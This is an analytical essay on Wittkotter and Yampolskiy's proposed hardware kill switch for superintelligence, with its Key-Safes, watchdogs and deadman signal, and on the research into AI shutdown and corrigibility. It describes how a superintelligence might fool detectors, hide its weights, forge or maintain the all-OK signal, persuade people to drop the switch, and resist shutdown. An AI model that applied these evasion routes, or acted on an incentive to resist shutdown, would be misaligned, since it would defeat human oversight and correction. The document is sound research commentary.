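# Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's Hardware Kill Switch for Artificial Superintelligence

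## What was proposed, and what it assumes

In 2021 Erland Wittkotter and Roman Yampolskiy proposed fitting every computing device in the world with a kill switch for artificial superintelligence. If a superintelligence turned hostile, people would send an authenticated signal by radio or over the internet, and separate security hardware in each device would lock the superintelligence out and delete its stored code and data. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy meant the switch as a last resort, but they also thought its existence would give a superintelligence a reason to obey the law.

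### The authors and their texts

Wittkotter describes himself on the web forum LessWrong as a physicist, mathematician, inventor and entrepreneur. He founded ASI Safety Lab, a company in Las Vegas. His working rule, which he gives in his profile and which explains much of the proposal, is that if the laws of nature don't forbid a technical solution, one probably exists and may even be simple. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His involvement is slightly surprising, because he argued in *On Controllability of AI* in 2020 that nobody can control a superintelligence that modifies itself.

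The idea is spread over three texts. Wittkotter alone wrote the one on encryption, *Trustworthy Encryption and Communication in an IT Ecosystem with Artificial Superintelligence*, for ASHES 2021, a hardware security workshop held that November. The bibliography site Researchr lists it at eleven pages and labels it "WaC", for "Wild-and-Crazy", the workshop's category for promising ideas at an early conceptual stage. Its inclusion in the proceedings therefore shows little more than that the organisers thought the idea worth discussing.

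Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's *Principles for New ASI Safety Paradigms* is the broadest statement of the scheme. They posted it on Preprints.org, without peer review, on 10 November 2021, put it on a second preprint server in December, and revised it in February 2022.

The third text, *Kill-Switch for Artificial Superintelligence*, deals with the switch itself. *Principles* lists it as unpublished, but it circulated as a PDF from ASI Safety Lab's website, with a file name that suggests a date of 14 December 2021. Donald Hobson, a mathematics graduate, quoted passages that show its assumptions in *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a critical reply posted on LessWrong in September 2024. Because Hobson chose those passages to attack them, they are a reliable guide to the paper's assumptions but not to the quality of its arguments.

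### Terms

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at most skills. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect ASI, if it arrives, to result from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own design and each improvement speeds up the next. They are most concerned about its skill at hacking. They also assume that at least some ASIs will act on their own initiative.

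A kill switch is a mechanism for stopping a system in an emergency. People now also use the term for much smaller things, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which targets the resources an AI agent needs to keep running (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's switch must also remove the program's files, because a program still on a disk can start again when the power comes back.

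A lot of research on switching AI off is about whether the AI would allow it. Shutdownability is the property of an AI that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the shutdown. But Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that many standard models of a rational agent give it a strong incentive to preserve itself, even without a survival instinct, because an agent that is off can't achieve its goal. Corrigibility is the wider disposition to accept correction from one's overseers, including shutdown. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy rely on neither property, because their switch is supposed to work on an ASI that is doing everything it can to stay on.

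AI boxing means confining an AI to an isolated environment with restricted contact with the outside world. Yampolskiy himself had suggested it, as had the philosopher David Chalmers. But in a passage that Hobson quotes, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy set boxing aside, arguing that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had shown how an ASI could get round many such barriers. Their proposal therefore assumes that the box has failed or was never built, and that the ASI is already loose on the world's computers.

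### The assumed adversary

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary instructions that a processor runs. Binary code is hard for people to read, which gives software some accidental protection. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume this protection would fail against ASI, because they treat the ability to modify any existing software at the binary level as its defining feature. They think even an AI of human-level intelligence could program in every language, use reverse-engineering tools to work out what a compiled program does, undo obfuscation (the deliberate scrambling of code), and disable the routines that some applications use to monitor themselves for attacks.

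The proposal assumes an AI that can rewrite all software. Wittkotter gave a reason for this later, in comments on what he calls "Hacker-AI", an AI specialised in breaking into systems. He wrote that reverse engineering is slow and tedious, but that it is "a finite game" with a known goal, so one can define rules and train an AI to play it. He admitted that his own experience of reverse engineering was limited. The argument seems sound, but it supports only an AI that can reverse-engineer a great deal of software, which is less than the proposal assumes.

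An adversary that can rewrite software can also steal cryptographic keys. When an ordinary computer encrypts a message, the key passes through the main processor, where a rewritten encryption program can copy it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy conclude that every key a main processor has ever handled counts as compromised. This conclusion is drastic because computers also use keys to check that an update comes from its vendor or that a website is authentic. Without trustworthy keys, an order to erase the ASI or a message cancelling that order could be forged.

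Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also assume that the ASI can hide, possibly on every digital device. One reader of the Hacker-AI posts thought this was a massive overestimate, since such a program would have to hide from everyone. Wittkotter answered that it would only have to fool the detection systems, which he guessed number at most in the tens of thousands, and that it could tamper with them. A detector running on a compromised machine reads whatever memory the machine gives it. The intruder can redirect the detector to a clean copy, let it finish its inspection, and then send it back.

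This argument is good for detectors that run on the infected machine but weaker for instruments outside it, though Wittkotter adds that human operators tend to take those instruments' readings at face value. There is also some recent evidence from AI far short of an ASI. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of them escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The attacks were staged and designed to be hard, and they provide little evidence about hiding on billions of machines. But the defenders missed many of them even though they owned the computers and knew roughly what they were looking for.

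The proposal also assumes that the defence can't rely on the ASI having any scruples. *Principles* gives deliberately unpleasant examples: drones that cut throats with their rotor blades, and threats to bankrupt a billionaire or poison a political leader's family. They are meant to show that an ASI could attack the people who run the defences as well as the machines.

The one remaining limit is physics. However clever the ASI is, it needs hardware to run on and somewhere to keep its data, and it can't rewrite a chip it has no connection to. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater later made a similar argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They answer people who treat a superintelligence as all but omnipotent by arguing that it would still operate within the constraints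 of computation, information theory and physics.

The premise is hard to dispute, but the physical limit only helps if people also control which parts of the physical world an ASI can reach. Physics permits data storage in DNA, for instance. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy recognize this problem and say that people must restrict an ASI's unsupervised access to living matter and nanomaterials, where it could store itself or compute without anyone being able to find it.

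Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider it prudent to design security against an adversary with the worst abilities one can conceive of, without predicting that such an adversary will exist. Security engineers commonly do this, because a defence that holds against the strongest attacker should also hold against weaker ones. They accept that an autonomous ASI may never exist, but say the hardware would still be worthwhile because it would improve cybersecurity and make products safer and infrastructure more resilient.

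That last claim matters more than its place in the paper suggests. Planning for the worst is easy to justify when the precaution is cheap, but this one involves changing or replacing every computer in the world. If the spin-off benefits turned out to be small, the case for it would depend on how likely a hostile ASI is, which is the question that worst-case planning was supposed to avoid. The worst-case assumption is also applied selectively. *Principles* lists "an unbreakable encryption technology" as a requirement of the whole scheme, so the proposal assumes an ASI that can defeat any software but not the security hardware.

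### The assumed remedy

The central step in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's argument is that if an ASI can rewrite any program, it can rewrite itself, including any safety rules its developers put in its code. They therefore put the protection in the ASI's environment, meaning the devices on which it runs.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also use safeguards outside the ASI to answer two impossibility results. One is Yampolskiy's own argument about control. The other is a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which draws on computability theory (the mathematics of what no algorithm can decide). According to *Principles*, both results depend on the assumptions that the safety features belong in the ASI's code and that someone must predict its behaviour before calling it safe. On that reading, neither result applies to safeguards outside the ASI.

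This seems right for the erasing itself, since hardware can delete a file without any forecast of what the file would have done. But whoever decides when to send the signal needs a forecast, or at least a warning. The kill-switch paper assumes, in the text that Hobson quotes, that people can detect early warning signs.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also want to change the goal from "control" to "safety". They observe that control needs a controller, and that everyone tacitly assumes the controller is human. They ask what would happen if humanity were gone, and whether the last person alive would have to switch the ASI off. They use "safety" to mean what still protects people after the first line of defence, which they call "security", has failed. They consider a kill switch inside a single AI system, like the kind Google's researchers had worked on, a useful security feature as long as the AI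 stays on one device, but insufficient for an ASI that can spread between devices.

"Safety" is attractive in practice because it allows for imperfect parts. Engineers routinely rely on overlapping measures, which can protect a system even if each sometimes fails, and how much overlap to pay for becomes a political and financial decision. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. This calculation doesn't hold against an intelligent attacker, which will look for whatever the three have in common, such as a supplier or an administrator. Redundancy probably still helps against an ASI, but nobody can say by how much.

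Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want an ASI to have some human limitations, so that it is mortal, vulnerable, identifiable, replaceable and subject to law. They don't propose to make it less intelligent, though Yampolskiy had co-written a 2018 paper suggesting roughly that, under the name "artificial stupidity". They want it to follow laws that people can change and enforce rather than its own ethical judgement, because an ASI with a conscience might sabotage farms out of concern for the animals, or poison a dictator. Whether the threat of erasure could make an ASI obey those laws is disputed.

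Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also want more than one ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world in which a single agency has the final say, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think an ASI with that power could build a digital dictatorship. People would have no other ASI to turn to for help. With many competing ASIs, people could punish or replace one and keep the rest, and could use some to inform on others. This works only if the ASIs don't join forces. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy count collusion between ASIs as an offence, so they evidently expect ASIs to have a motive for it.

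The proposal also depends on governments to make the hardware mandatory in all new devices, accept it in every jurisdiction, and legally allow the destruction of any device without it once the signal goes out. In the passages that Hobson quotes, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that authenticated signals can reach all devices, that states can harden their infrastructure and security services sufficiently, and that states' representatives have already agreed on a secure way to decide together to end the ASI's existence. Hobson calls this a "wishlist of things you are never going to get".

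*Principles* acknowledges that if some countries stay out, a local ASI could take over one of them and remain a threat to all the others. It also asks what would happen if a rogue ASI had compromised the government of China, Russia or the United States. It has no technical answer, and says that technical solutions are limited without full political commitment. Countries would also have to cooperate early, because safety would probably depend on how well the leading states had prepared before any ASI appeared. The proposal therefore asks governments for a very large expense while the danger is still hypothetical.

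### The six principles

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy organise the scheme under six principles:

1. Kill ASI: people can erase every ASI, or a chosen one, from all devices and keep it from returning.
2. Protect people: an ASI can't injure, rob, blackmail or bribe them.
3. Preserve progress: services that an ASI has developed keep working without it, and cooperative ASIs can survive a global kill in protected facilities called ASI Shelters.
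4. Separate ASI from human activity: an ASI's programs, files and network traffic are always distinguishable from people's.
5. Detect rule violations: automated, covert checks catch an ASI that breaks the rules and record the evidence.
6. Govern the relationship: laws, rewards and penalties give ASIs a reason to work for people.

The principles depend on one another. Leaders who feared losing the services that ASIs provide might never send the kill signal, so the ability to kill ASIs is of little use unless progress would survive their removal. Separation makes erasure and policing easier, because an ASI that must use only its own file formats and network channels has fewer places to hide. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider the technology for killing an ASI the easiest part of the programme to build.

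## How the kill switch would work

An ASI needs electricity, a processor, a network connection and memory, and the kill switch targets the memory. Cutting the power only pauses the ASI, because its files are still on the disk. If it loses one processor or network, it can use another. But its code and data make it that particular ASI, so Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* that people can kill it only by cleaning or destroying the memory that holds them. They would leave the power and the network on as bait, since an ASI that uses them may reveal where it keeps its files.

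In the non-destructive version of the kill switch, people recover each infected device so that it works for them with most or all of its features, keep the ASI from reinfecting it, and delete the ASI's data or lock it so that no ASI can use it. Destroying every infected device would also work, but people need their computers.

In the November 2021 version of *Principles*, deleting or locking the data was permanent. The February 2022 revision allowed the lock to be temporary and deletion to be a separate step that people would order only if needed. A temporary lock makes a mistaken lockdown reversible, but it also leaves the ASI's files on the disk, so a locked ASI isn't yet dead by Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's definition.

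### Key-Safes

The rest of the design depends on encryption keys that an ASI can't steal, because a device must be able to verify that a Kill-ASI signal (the message that activates the switch) is genuine. In a passage that Hobson quotes from the kill-switch paper, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy warn that an ASI with stolen keys could also forge the regular "all-OK" signal. Devices would then keep running normally after the ASI had disabled the people or systems responsible for the real signal.

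Their solution is the Key-Safe, which comes from Wittkotter's ASHES paper on encryption. A Key-Safe stores keys in hardware, and a separate unit does the encrypting and decrypting so that the main processor never has access to the keys. This unit might use a Harvard architecture, which has separate pathways for instructions and data, so that nothing an attacker sends as data can run as an instruction. Each Key-Safe protects its keys with a "physically unclonable function", a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations.

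Many computers already have a similar security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, that can hold a private key and use it without releasing it. But the main processor usually still does most of the encryption, so the key that unlocks a disk, for instance, typically ends up in ordinary memory. The Key-Safe design would keep such keys out of ordinary memory.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would hide public keys as well as private ones, which is unusual. In public-key cryptography, each party keeps its private key secret but can safely give the matching public key to anyone. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy worry that software on the main processor could pose as an encryption unit and learn a conversation's temporary keys. If public keys pass only between Key-Safes, starting in the factory, such software can't take part. Devices would refer to each key by its hashcode, a short fingerprint computed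 from it.

However, this system is incompatible with the encryption that now protects the web. *Principles* treats the necessary protocol changes as minimal, but every website and device would have to adopt them.

A Key-Safe might still leak keys, so an important service would have many equivalent ones, and each device would get only a few. Suppose a service has 1,000 keys and gives each device five at random. If a thief takes a key from one laptop and uses it from another, there is a 99.5% chance that the second laptop wasn't given that key, which would expose the theft. But if the thief posed as the first laptop, the keys would match. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also concede that an attacker who only reads messages could go unnoticed. In 2022 Wittkotter suggested keeping independent counts of transactions and bytes exchanged, which might catch some impostors.

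### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a separate piece of hardware on the data bus, the wiring that connects a disk or network card to the processor and main memory. Software on the main processor can't reach the disk or the network without using this wiring, so it can't go round the watchdog. It can't read or change the watchdog's own program either. *Principles* describes four of them:

- The executable watchdog guards the drive that holds programs. It computes the hashcode of every program, script and configuration file, compares it with a list from a trusted server, and stops files with unknown hashcodes from loading. It also handles software updates.
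- The content watchdog controls access to the user's own files. Every request to create, read, change or delete one goes through it, which should expose ransomware. It also reports an ASI that stores its data in the file formats people use.
- The network watchdog compares traffic with the data formats that software makers have declared, and blocks or reports whatever doesn't fit.
- The processor watchdog freezes the processor for a millisecond, without warning, and searches its memory for programs that an ASI has altered or that have secretly used the disk, the network, the camera or the microphone.

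The watchdogs report violations to outside recorders without alerting the ASI. They depend on Key-Safes to stop the ASI from forging the server's messages, because forged messages could let it add its own programs to the approved list.

Most of these checks are familiar. Secure boot, a standard feature of modern PCs, checks the digital signatures of the software that starts the computer. Many companies use allowlists, which block every program that an administrator hasn't approved. But the operating system normally enforces the allowlist, so an attacker who controls the operating system can switch the allowlist off. Moving the check to separate hardware seems like a real improvement.

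A list of approved hashcodes offers less protection against approved programs that have flaws than against unapproved programs. Attackers have defeated secure boot by supplying an old startup program that its maker had signed before anyone noticed its flaw. A flawed program on the hashcode list would likewise be allowed to run until someone removed its entry. The watchdogs have also had little outside scrutiny. The November 2021 version of the paper lists Wittkotter's separate papers on the executable, content and network watchdogs as unpublished.

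### One laptop in a Kill-ASI event

When the owner of a laptop with all of this hardware opens a word processor, the executable watchdog computes the program's hashcode, finds it on a stored copy of the approved list, and lets the program load. If an ASI had changed a single instruction, the hashcode would be different and the program wouldn't load. Permitted ASI software runs only in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), which accepts only code that a central repository has certified.

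When the Kill-ASI signal arrives, the laptop authenticates it. The kill switch, which could be built into one of the watchdogs, then puts the laptop into "ASI Safe Mode". This locks the virtual machine against ordinary ASI activity and protects the laptop from reinfection. The laptop can then delete the ASI's code. After that, it serves as a detector for network traffic from any ASI that has survived nearby, or as a honeypot, a machine that looks vulnerable so that intruders reveal themselves. According to *Principles*, the owner notices no difference throughout.

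An ASI might try to stop people from sending the signal, for instance by killing them. The laptop therefore has a deadman switch, which automatically activates the kill switch if the regular all-OK signal stops arriving. The November 2021 version doesn't include the deadman switch, but the kill-switch paper and the February 2022 revision do.

People could also use the system to terminate a single ASI, though this is harder than killing them all. The laptop would have to find that ASI's files and leave the others unharmed, whereas to kill every ASI it only has to distinguish ASI software from human software, and it can lock the whole virtual machine. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would give each ASI private storage and encryption within an ASI Shelter, so that one couldn't impersonate another. That would help with a registered ASI, but a rogue one could copy itself in an altered form, with new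 hashcodes and no label. People might then have to kill every ASI to be sure of terminating the rogue one.

### Programs and weights

The laptop could block the altered word processor because the alteration was in a program. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that an ASI also consists of executable code. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their abilities lie mostly in their weights, the huge sets of numbers that training adjusts. A fairly short, general-purpose program loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The same program, with the same hashcode, can run a harmless translation model or a dangerous model.

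Suppose an ASI saves its weights on the laptop as an ordinary model file, and the owner has an approved program for running AI models. The executable watchdog checks the program and lets it load. It doesn't check the weights, because they aren't a program, a script or, on any normal reading, a configuration file. The laptop is probably too small to run a whole ASI, but it could store part of one, and the weights would also go unchecked in a data centre with enough computing power to run the whole ASI.

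The program has to read the weights through the content watchdog, so that watchdog would at least detect the file. But it enforces a rule against unauthorised ASI software using human file formats. The program doesn't break that rule, because it is approved human software reading a format that people use for their own models. The processor watchdog checks for altered programs, and there aren't any. Its description also covers only the main processor's cache and memory, whereas large neural networks usually run on graphics chips with their own memory.

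Treating weights like programs and loading only files with approved hashcodes would close this gap only for models that people use exactly as the developer published them. People often retrain models on their own data, which produces a new file with a new hashcode each time. An ASI could also hide pieces of its weights in photographs or encrypted archives and use approved software to reassemble them. The content watchdog therefore narrows the gap at best. Closing it would require a way to tell from the weights what a network will do, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

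Plain text creates a similar problem when an AI agent reads it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, which runs on the user's computer and works best with complete access to the user's digital life. It can manage email, browse the web and run other programs. A message in the inbox could change what such an agent does without changing its program, so the hashcode check would not detect the change.

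Erasure is still possible, because after a Kill-ASI signal, devices could lock every program that runs neural networks and delete every model file they recognise. But that would also remove a lot of software that people rely on, and the laptop's owner would notice.

### Objections and replies

Hobson objects that encryption protects a message only between encryption and decryption, and that an ASI can attack at either end. It could change the keyboard settings between keystrokes, so the encryption unit receives the ASI's text instead of the user's. Or it could obtain a whole device, have the circuit board cut open, and make the Key-Safe decrypt whatever it likes.

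Wittkotter had partly anticipated this in 2022, when he noted that an attacker who can send requests to a security chip can impersonate its owner. He proposed using several security components, each with its own operating system, that would watch one another for misuse. The system would secretly replace suspect keys and keep the old ones as bait. This is a reasonable defense against software that misuses a chip inside a working computer, but a much weaker one against a thief who has the circuit board and can disconnect the other components. It offers no protection if the ASI persuades a user to send a message.

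Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede in *Principles* that an ASI could also plant a backdoor in the security hardware while engineers are designing it. They reply that watchdog designs should be open, as with RISC-V, so that many experts can check every change. But RISC-V is only an open standard for the instructions a processor executes, and companies can build closed chips that follow it, so the watchdogs would need open circuit designs as well.

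Publishing the design would make a backdoor in it harder to hide, but experts can still miss one. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Publishing the design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Checking that requires examining finished chips, and an inspection that destroys the chip can cover only a sample.

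The deadman switch has a different problem, because an all-OK signal can fail to arrive when nothing is wrong. Suppose a device locks itself after missing three daily signals in a row, and each signal has a one in a hundred chance of not getting through. If the failures are independent, the chance of missing a given three is one in a million. With ten billion devices, about ten thousand would lock themselves by mistake every day. The failures wouldn't always be independent, since a jammer, a satellite fault or a long power cut could make a whole region miss the signal at once. If the transmitters failed, the lockdown could be global. Waiting longer before locking would reduce the false alarms but give a real attacker more time.

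Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's best reply would be that a false lockdown should do little harm, because Safe Mode shuts out ASIs while people go on using their devices, and deletion can wait for a separate order. That is a good reason not to let the deadman switch control deletion. But the reply assumes that Safe Mode has no side effects and that essential services can run without an ASI.

The signal can also continue when it should stop. Hobson imagines a security camera recording an operator's password and a robot later entering it to keep the all-OK signal going. Key-Safes don't prevent this, because the message would be properly encrypted and sent from the right machine.

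### The "Hacker-AI" posts

In his 2022 posts on Hacker-AI, Wittkotter kept the Key-Safes and watchdogs but had the components guard one another. He wanted to automate low-level security completely, because attacks could be very fast and an attacker can deceive or blackmail people. Full automation removes some of the targets for Hobson's robot, but it leaves nobody to notice that an alarm is false. Wittkotter also wanted developers to register their software by hashcode, so that investigators could trace malicious code to its source.

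The most practical change was a version that needs no new hardware and instead puts the watchdogs in a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. People could install it much sooner, but Wittkotter accepted that an advanced Hacker-AI could defeat it, since the keys would still pass through the main processor. He also thought software alone would have little chance of removing a Hacker-AI that had entrenched itself. In *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, he had suggested that the first Hacker-AI could be the only one, because it might be impossible to remove.

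This creates a problem for the hardware too, because people would have to design it on existing computers. If a Hacker-AI were already on the developers' machines, Wittkotter admitted in a comment, "we have a huge problem", since it could put backdoors into the defences. His follow-up post, *Safe Development of Hacker-AI Countermeasures*, assumes that developers couldn't detect this sabotage as it happened. They would recognise a strange change in their source code, but not an extra feature added during compilation.

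He plans to catch the sabotage later and repair it quickly. Developers would save the compiled code on media that nobody can alter, such as CDs, and inspect it once they had built simpler, more trustworthy checking tools. They would work in "digital clean rooms", on basic computers with no wireless hardware and with network sockets, microphones and spare USB ports disabled. Different developers would also compile the same source code independently and compare the results. This is a sensible way to expose one corrupted compiler, but it needs at least one clean machine, because a Hacker-AI that controlled all of them could add the same backdoor to every copy.

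Wittkotter expected the first version of the defences to have faults but hoped it would help people build a safer second one. He was much less hopeful about starting late, and wrote that he would be very surprised if defenders could protect the work once one country had used a Hacker-AI to attack another.

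## Would a superintelligence that can be killed obey?

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect the threat of erasure to keep an ASI within the law, much as courts deter criminals and nuclear powers deter one another. In *Principles* they say that earlier research on switching AI off had not fully understood this deterrent effect. They want to deter the ASI itself, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI.

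### The case for obedience

The threat of being killed would hardly deter an ASI that could break rules unnoticed. People would therefore install many detection tools in advance and leave most of them dormant. Once an ASI appeared, they would switch some on without letting it learn which ones or when. The tools would check samples of its activity and report in secret, so an ASI that had broken a rule could never be sure it had gone undetected. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think this uncertainty could replace total surveillance.

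After finding several violations of one kind, people would confront every ASI and offer to pardon whatever it confessed and explained. They could terminate any ASI that left out even one violation they had evidence of. If they had evidence of a random tenth of an ASI's violations, it would have a 41% chance of being caught if it hid five and an 88% chance if it hid twenty. ASIs would also have to report one another's offences, which would make conspiracies risky.

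ASIs would earn a special currency by lawfully solving problems for people, and would spend it on computing resources. ASI Shelters, probably run by states, would hold backups from which people could revive cooperative ASIs after a global kill. Both incentives would give an ASI that was already hiding a reason to come out and accept the law.

The deadman switch would tie the ASI's survival to humanity's, because the all-OK signal should stop if nobody is left to send it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call this "Mutual Survival Interest". They promised it in the November 2021 version of *Principles*, before they added the deadman switch.

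This argument is attractive because it assumes only that the ASI looks ahead, believes the threat and has something to lose, not that it is benevolent. Almost any long-term goal would give it something to lose.

The pardons seem to me the weakest part of the package, or at least the part that most needs more rules. An ASI has little reason to obey if it can confess when asked and keep what it gained. People could take back some gains, such as stolen computing time, but not secrets the ASI has learned.

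### How likely the punishment must be

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy don't put numbers on their threat. A simple calculation, which isn't theirs, shows how much it would have to achieve. Let C be the value to the ASI of complying, D the value of defying people successfully, and K the value of being killed. If q is the chance that people catch and kill a defiant ASI, defiance is worth (1 − q)D + qK on average. Obedience pays if C is at least that large, which means:

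q ≥ (D − C)/(D − K)

With C = 10, D = 100 and K = 0, q must be at least 0.90. If successful defiance is worth 1,000 instead of 100, q must be at least 0.99. The second case is probably more realistic. An obedient ASI would live on a quota, while one that defeated humanity could have the world's resources indefinitely, which is much more than most human criminals stand to gain.

Making q that high is hard. People have to detect the offence, their leaders have to order the kill, and the erasure has to work, which is in doubt for an ASI that has spread worldwide. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, q is only about 0.86. Deterrence also depends on the ASI's own estimate of q rather than its true value, so an ASI that wrongly believed it had found a way round the switch would attack anyway.

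Shelters encourage surrender, but they also make obedience harder to secure, because the prospect of revival makes defeat less bad for the superintelligence. If that prospect raises K from 0 to 5 in the first example, q must rise from 0.90 to about 0.95.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would answer that only cooperative ASIs get a place in a shelter. The shelter then makes complying more valuable. If it raises C from 10 to 15 while K stays at 0, the required q falls to 0.85. But an ASI could leave a backup in a shelter and send out a copy to break the law. The backup would survive the copy's defeat unless people could trace the copy back to it.

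Abolishing shelters wouldn't solve the problem either, because a global kill also erases ASIs that have done nothing wrong, which weakens their incentive to obey. If an obedient ASI expects a one-in-five chance of dying that way, complying is worth 8 to it instead of 10, and q must be 0.92.

### What an ASI might do instead

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy themselves expect an ASI to do everything it can to escape the threat. It might disable the kill switches, or acquire the ability to destroy humanity so that leaders would be afraid to send the signal, as in nuclear mutually assured destruction. It might also build a technological refuge that people wouldn't suspect or couldn't reach. Each of these would lower q.

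Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think the easiest course for an ASI would be to persuade people to give up the switch. Their rules forbid an ASI to talk to political leaders unsupervised or to join public debates on matters that concern it. But the threat of erasure is supposed to enforce those rules, so they are a poor way to protect the switch. Hobson imagines an ASI convincing 99.9% of humanity that ASI is impossible, which would leave a few worried people to organise an erasure that almost everyone opposed. The ASI might not need to lie. The switch would be expensive, could cause false lockdowns and would give great power to whoever controlled the signal, so an ASI could help the people already making those points.

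Armstrong (2010) described the basic problem in *Utility indifference*, more than a decade before the proposal. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Before defecting, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligence. With a deadman switch, the AI must instead keep the all-OK signal going, either by keeping people alive, as Wittkotter and Yampolskiy intend, or by seizing the transmitter.

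Wittkotter and Yampolskiy admit that deterrence fails against an ASI that doesn't understand it. They describe a system that takes a harmless goal to extremes without grasping what will happen if it attacks people, and they note that no chess or Go program has come to understand deterrence on its own. Today's language models can explain deterrence, but a threat might still not change what they do. If an ASI ignored threats, only killing it would help. If criminals or a government were using an ASI as a tool, people would have to identify and deter the users.

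Another difficulty is their assumption that an ASI will fiercely resist being switched off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a machine that didn't evolve by natural selection needn't care about survival. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that safety planning should assume it does. That assumption is cautious when designing the switch but optimistic when relying on it as a deterrent, because the threat of being erased wouldn't deter an ASI that doesn't mind dying. For example, an ASI that wanted only to carry out one attack, and could finish before anyone responded, would lose nothing if people erased it afterwards.

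### AIs that don't want to resist

Most researchers on shutdown try to change the AI's motives instead. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist and then restrain it, because a smarter-than-human system might evade restraints its makers thought were secure. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They also cite Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to refuse correction. An ASI that obeys out of fear fits that description rather well.

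Wittkotter and Yampolskiy could reply that nobody knows how to build an ASI without such motives, or how to stop it from acquiring them once it can modify itself. I think that is fair, and people can try both approaches.

The best-known model of a willing AI is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

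- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

The robot gains 6 by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's choice gives it information it didn't have. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring to the human are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it also sees a 1% chance that the human will stop it by mistake, deferring is worth only 9.9, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

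Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to people who make mistakes of any kind. They assume that the human makes the right choice with some probability. In the example above, deferring still beats acting if the human is right more than about 54% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, the human must be right about 98% of the time. The incentive to defer is therefore weakest for an AI that is confident in its own judgement and has little confidence in the human's, as might well be true of an ASI.

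The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that programmers' errors in the AI's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey. The result also gives little reassurance about Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's ASI, which, unlike the robot in the game, may not aim to help.

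Soares and colleagues examined an AI that may not share human goals. It pursues its task until someone presses a shutdown button, and after that it gets value from shutting down. They proved that if shutting down is worth too little, the AI will give up some value to keep people from pressing the button. If it is worth too much, the AI will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Armstrong's solution was to make the two outcomes equally valuable, which leaves the AI indifferent between them but gives it no reason to keep the button working.

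The philosopher Elliott Thornley extended this work in 2024 with three theorems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises them as showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the button, even at some loss to themselves. Patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful but can also strengthen this incentive. Thornley leaves open whether such an agent would always lose enough by tampering to be deterred. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy in effect propose to increase that loss.

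In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophic risk. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, and not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the result wouldn't apply to an agent that objected to tampering. Thorstad also describes a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has made a request, and an AI's might too. That is a good reason not to treat resistance as inevitable, but it isn't a method for training an ASI to have such preferences.

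Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), treat shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and argue that safety needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), would make shutdown an AI's only final goal, in which case a threat to kill it would act as a reward.

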